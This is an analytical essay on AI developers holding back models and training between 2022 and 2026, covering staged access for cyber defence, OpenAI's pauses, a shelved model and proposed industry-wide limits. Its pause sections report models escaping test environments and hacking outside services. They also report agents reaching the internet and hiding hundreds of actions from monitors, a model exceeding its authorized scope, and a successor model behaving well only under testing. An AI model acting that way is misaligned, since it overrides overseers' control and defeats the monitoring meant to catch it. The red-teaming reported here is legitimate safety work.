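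Talk of a race can be self-serving and still be true. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including companies' competition for a small number of talented researchers. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race between the United States and China largely a fiction, but accepts that companies, most of them American, are racing each other to AGI. Many people inside those companies also want help in slowing down, which is hard to explain as a sales pitch. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees asked the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

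The criticism is therefore stronger against claims about a race with China than against the idea that companies race each other. But fear of China can still speed up the race between companies, because lawmakers who reject a safety rule out of that fear also leave American companies freer to rush to compete with one another.

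## What happened when developers held back

Several companies have slowed down without a law requiring it. Their rivals' reactions are the best available evidence of what a company loses by holding back and whether others follow.

### The first Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, explains that the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. Google was also holding back LaMDA. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the two companies' caution delayed public access to capable chatbots by about half a year.

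Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, once it judged that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, it had given up the chance to start the chatbot market. Amodei told Time magazine in 2024 that he suspected the decision to wait had been right but that it was not clear-cut.

Anthropic's restraint may even have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders pushed it out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, OpenAI had heard about the model but not about the decision to hold it back, and competitors have no reason to match restraint they don't know about.

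OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on March 14, 2023. In between, it asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching would affect "acceleration risk", its name for the danger that a launch sets off a race, lowers safety standards and brings powerful AI sooner. According to the GPT-4 system card, the forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or if it publicized GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

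OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, so nobody can check the first forecast, and the card does not give the size of the effect the forecasters expected. The card does raise a doubt about quiet launches, because OpenAI had learned from recent deployments that such launches achieve less when anyone can easily try the new capability. ChatGPT, which it introduced as a modest research preview, is the obvious example.

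Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and Google opened Bard a week later. With a six-month delay, OpenAI would have lost customers without stopping those two launches. But Google was responding to ChatGPT, so the best time for OpenAI to delay without losing many customers had probably passed by March 2023.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried a middle course with Claude Mythos Preview, announcing the model but giving it only to selected partners, in a program named Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model worried people because Britain's AI Security Institute found it was the first to complete a simulated multi-step break-in to a computer network from start to finish. The paper also reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox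 browser, used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before any public release, roughly ten times the number found with Claude Opus 4.6.

According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since February 24, but the public still could not buy it four months later. Anthropic has since reserved the Mythos line for approved organizations and sold a separate line, Fable, to everyone else.

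OpenAI matched part of the capability in the same month, when it released GPT-5.5 to the public. That model also completed a simulated network attack, though in only one of ten attempts. OpenAI must have been working on it before Anthropic's announcement, so the release was hardly a response. Still, it left Anthropic's partners with less of a head start than might be expected from the restriction.

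Competitors also copied the restriction. OpenAI later reserved GPT-6 Cyber for approved security customers, and Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected security specialists for 12 days before its wider release. Unlike the first Claude, Mythos Preview was held back publicly, so other companies could see the restriction. Not every delay in 2026 was voluntary. AI Futures Notes mentions that the United States used export controls to delay Claude Fable and restricted the public deployment of GPT-5.6.

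It is hard to say how much the restriction hurt Anthropic. The company gave up sales of its best model, but its revenue grew enormously over the same period, and the announcement advertised its technical lead. A company with weaker products on sale might have lost much more by making the same choice.

### How a head start helps defenders

Staged access means giving defenders a model before the public gets it. Landolt and colleagues represent it as a game in which a developer first chooses how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaw.

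The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair (a patch), test it and release it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker can also study a published patch to work out what it fixes. Each step has a fixed chance of success every week, so a step with a 25 percent chance takes four weeks on average.

The paper estimates these chances for five models. With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31 percent chance each week of finding the flaw and a 26 percent chance of turning it into an attack. The defender has the same chance of finding it, then 31 percent for writing the patch and 37 percent for testing it. For an attacker left with Opus 4.6, the chances are 22 and 14 percent. Adding up the average waits for a single flaw, and leaving out attacks based on published patches, gives these times:

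| When attackers get Mythos Preview | Attack ready | Patch sent out |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| After 4 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| After 12 weeks | 10.4 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Never | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the model at once, the attacker wins because it has fewer steps to complete. The attacker also wins if neither side gets it. With Opus 4.6 on both sides, the attack is ready in 11.7 weeks and the patch in 13.2. The defender wins only when it has the better model and keeps that advantage long enough.

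In the full model with two flaws, the developer does best with a head start of 24 weeks, which lowers the share of weeks with an attack from 34 percent under an immediate public release to 27 percent. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random and found that some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the model.

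The length of the best head start is much less certain than the direction. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results. The loss from delay is an assumption, and a larger loss would shorten the best head start.

The most important omission for a race is competition between developers, which Landolt and colleagues leave for future work. A head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model from anyone. In the simplified example, the defender needs about 11 weeks before the two sides are level, but the median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted only about seven weeks. A rival's model doesn't necessarily end the head start, since it may refuse to help with attacks. Open-weight models are much harder to guard, but on Epoch's figures they trail by six to seven months in cyber skills. That lag would be long enough for the 24 weeks, unless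 a rival sold a poorly protected closed model first.

Defenders also have to use the time that a head start gives them. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to get in. In the model, the bank's liability for a breach determines how hard it works during its head start.

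Making the bank fully liable is not always best. A bank with more at stake searches harder for flaws, but an attacker who expects them to be fixed hurries, and the bank's extra spending on defense can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start reduces this problem because the attacker has no access while the bank searches. In the main case Gans studies, where the bank starts with few flaws, full liability is best if the head start is long enough. If everyone else loses a lot by waiting for access, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better. The best policy can be to withhold the model, stage access or release it immediately, depending on the size of these losses.

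### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, each time after its models had done something they should not have. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened their training environments. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

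The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It went further than the first, stopping both reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed both on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, though OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to escape without its monitors detecting them.

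The 11-day pause produced repairs that OpenAI had already needed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. It also mentions a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

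OpenAI lost little ground by pausing. The two pauses totaled 25 days. Scores on Epoch's index have recently risen by 14 points a year, so OpenAI would have fallen only about one point behind even if all its progress had stopped for that long. Much of its research continued during the pauses.

Rivals did not obviously take advantage of the August pause. On August 19, Siegler described the frontier as "sort of paused" and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had been holding models back. He listed other possible explanations for the lull, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to cut spending before going public. The lull ended when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1 and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

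The September pause had even less effect on launches. On the third day, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI had stopped training its next models but could still sell those it had finished.

OpenAI made both pauses in response to a failure that had already happened. They are good evidence that it will stop briefly to repair a known fault, but they don't show whether it would stop for a danger it only predicts, or for months instead of days.

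### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had canceled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI therefore had no new flagship for 75 days, from September 3 to November 17. During that time, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower price, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests, Mynavi News reports. OpenAI did sell a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, but its rivals took the top places in the ranking.

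The release of GPT-6.2 Astra ended the gap. If it is a repaired successor to the shelved model, as its version number suggests, OpenAI's customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned, depending on the October date. That would be a long delay in a market where many models lead for only a few weeks, but it would give researchers very little time to study why models exceed their authority.

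The new model was a cautious choice only in some respects. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Both Astra and the smaller Sol reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, writes that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers could use both models from the first day. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of customers first, so with the new models it was relying more on safeguards within its products and less on delaying wider access.

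### Holding back the wrong thing

AI Futures Notes, a newsletter from the AI Futures Project, expresses doubt that withholding a model from the public makes the world safer. It argues that once a company internally uses a model that can do AI research, the model helps build its successor and so influences what the successor will try to do. If the first model has the wrong goals, testing the successor before its public launch may come too late. The successor might behave well during the tests, or help its developer argue for deployment.

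When a company delays public deployment, the public, legislators and outside researchers see only older models and may not realize how far the technology has come. The newsletter therefore recommends against delaying deployment unless the company also slows development and internal use.

The newsletter concedes that waiting probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release also lets competitors use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, which the newsletter considers plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing early. A company that learns to delay a launch might also find it easier to delay development later. The author is "far from confident" that such delays do net harm.

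How far the criticism applies depends on what a company actually stopped:

| Case | Training | Use inside the company | Public launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Continued | Safety research | Delayed by about a year |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Continued | From February 24 | Restricted to partners |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Partly stopped for two weeks | Other research continued | Astra followed on September 3 |
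| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning stopped for 11 days | Stopped for 11 days for frontier models | Sol and Luna launched during the pause |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | New models wait 14 days before helping with research | Continued |

Mythos Preview fits the criticism best. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November delay come closer to what AI Futures Notes recommends, since both companies slowed their internal work while still selling finished models. Both of OpenAI's pauses are over. Anthropic's delay will run until at least mid-December if it lasts the promised six weeks.

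Holding back for eleven days or six weeks will make little difference if everyone else continues. Gan's model suggests that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing shows why other companies need to see that restraint. Attempts at a common rule began in the summer of 2026.

### A letter, an essay and an accord

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer announced a pause. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI company employees to the American government, asked only for the capacity to slow automated research. It does not bind anyone, including the signatories' employers.

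On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist supported the same idea in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also said that OpenAI was concentrating its research on AI that improves itself because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier. His position is consistent if OpenAI would stop once the other laboratories did, but until then OpenAI's research gives them a reason to continue.

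Six days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The industry would coordinate on the pace of progress.
- Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators have since published findings from inside both companies, but METR's examination of Anthropic had begun a month before the essay, so the promise did not cause it. In its stock market filing, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The November delay in pretraining went further than either the essay's promise or the filing required.

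The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 has the most prominent signatories: Donald Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its provisions cover how companies supervise themselves, so a company could comply fully without slowing down.

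### A shared measure of training progress

A common speed limit needs a common speedometer. On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one and published OpenAI's own readings.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Perplexity measures how badly it does so on text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

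If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of about 0.76 means that the model typically gives the correct token a 47 percent probability, and a score of about 0.69 means 50 percent. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to one that scored about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

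OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Altman endorsed the idea. However, OpenAI has not promised to stop at any particular score.

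Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 760. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens averages 0.76 per token, while one that divides it into 1,100 averages 0.69 and appears to have entered the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the passage gives both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested such a measure. Developers would also need a shared set of test texts that none of them had trained on.

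A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only the gains from pretraining. thezvi notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and other later training. A limit based on perplexity alone, set just beyond GPT-4, would have allowed nearly all of it. That is a strong reason to take Pachocki's "other measurements" seriously, though he has not said which ones should count.

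Publishing the scores could also encourage rivals. Pachocki accepts that it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He has also told them roughly what score preceded the mathematical results and where he expects the next leap. A company that doubted whether more pretraining was worth the money now has reason to reconsider.

Microsoft responded within days by reporting a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic had not published a comparable score. thezvi suggests that securities law might prevent Anthropic from doing so until December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. So far, only Microsoft has followed OpenAI in disclosing its progress, and no company has accepted a limit.

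### Incumbents, competition law and China

Siegler reports the cynical view that leading companies want to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. Rules that require expensive audits can favor large companies, but a limit on the most capable models stops the leaders first. Under a limit of 0.70, Microsoft could keep improving from 0.819 while a company already at the limit waited. The leaders would keep their customers and computers but lose some of their technical lead.

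The companies' lobbying is a better reason for suspicion. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed in a post on X to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Those efforts don't fit the drawbridge theory very well, since a company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals might welcome such audits. But they are also odd for a company that says it wants enforceable standards.

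Competition law is a practical obstacle to agreements between developers to hold back. American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to launch later looks much like an agreement to sell less. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging poor engineering. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

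These cases leave companies several ways to slow down. Each can decide alone to wait, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Companies can also ask legislators for a binding limit and, if the government imposes one, they don't need an agreement among themselves. Shared methods for testing models are also less risky than a private deal on launch dates. Pachocki's shared limits are more doubtful because they are meant to stop companies from competing beyond a certain point. Developers would be wise to get approval from the authorities before accepting them.

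No American agreement binds Chinese developers, which is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's main reason for rejecting a pause. The objection is much stronger against a long slowdown than a short one. If Chinese companies are six to twelve months behind, as Amodei believes, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The delay would use up less if those companies depend on copying new American models. A year's delay could use up the whole lead. A slowdown that long would need China's participation and a way for each country to check that the other had slowed down.
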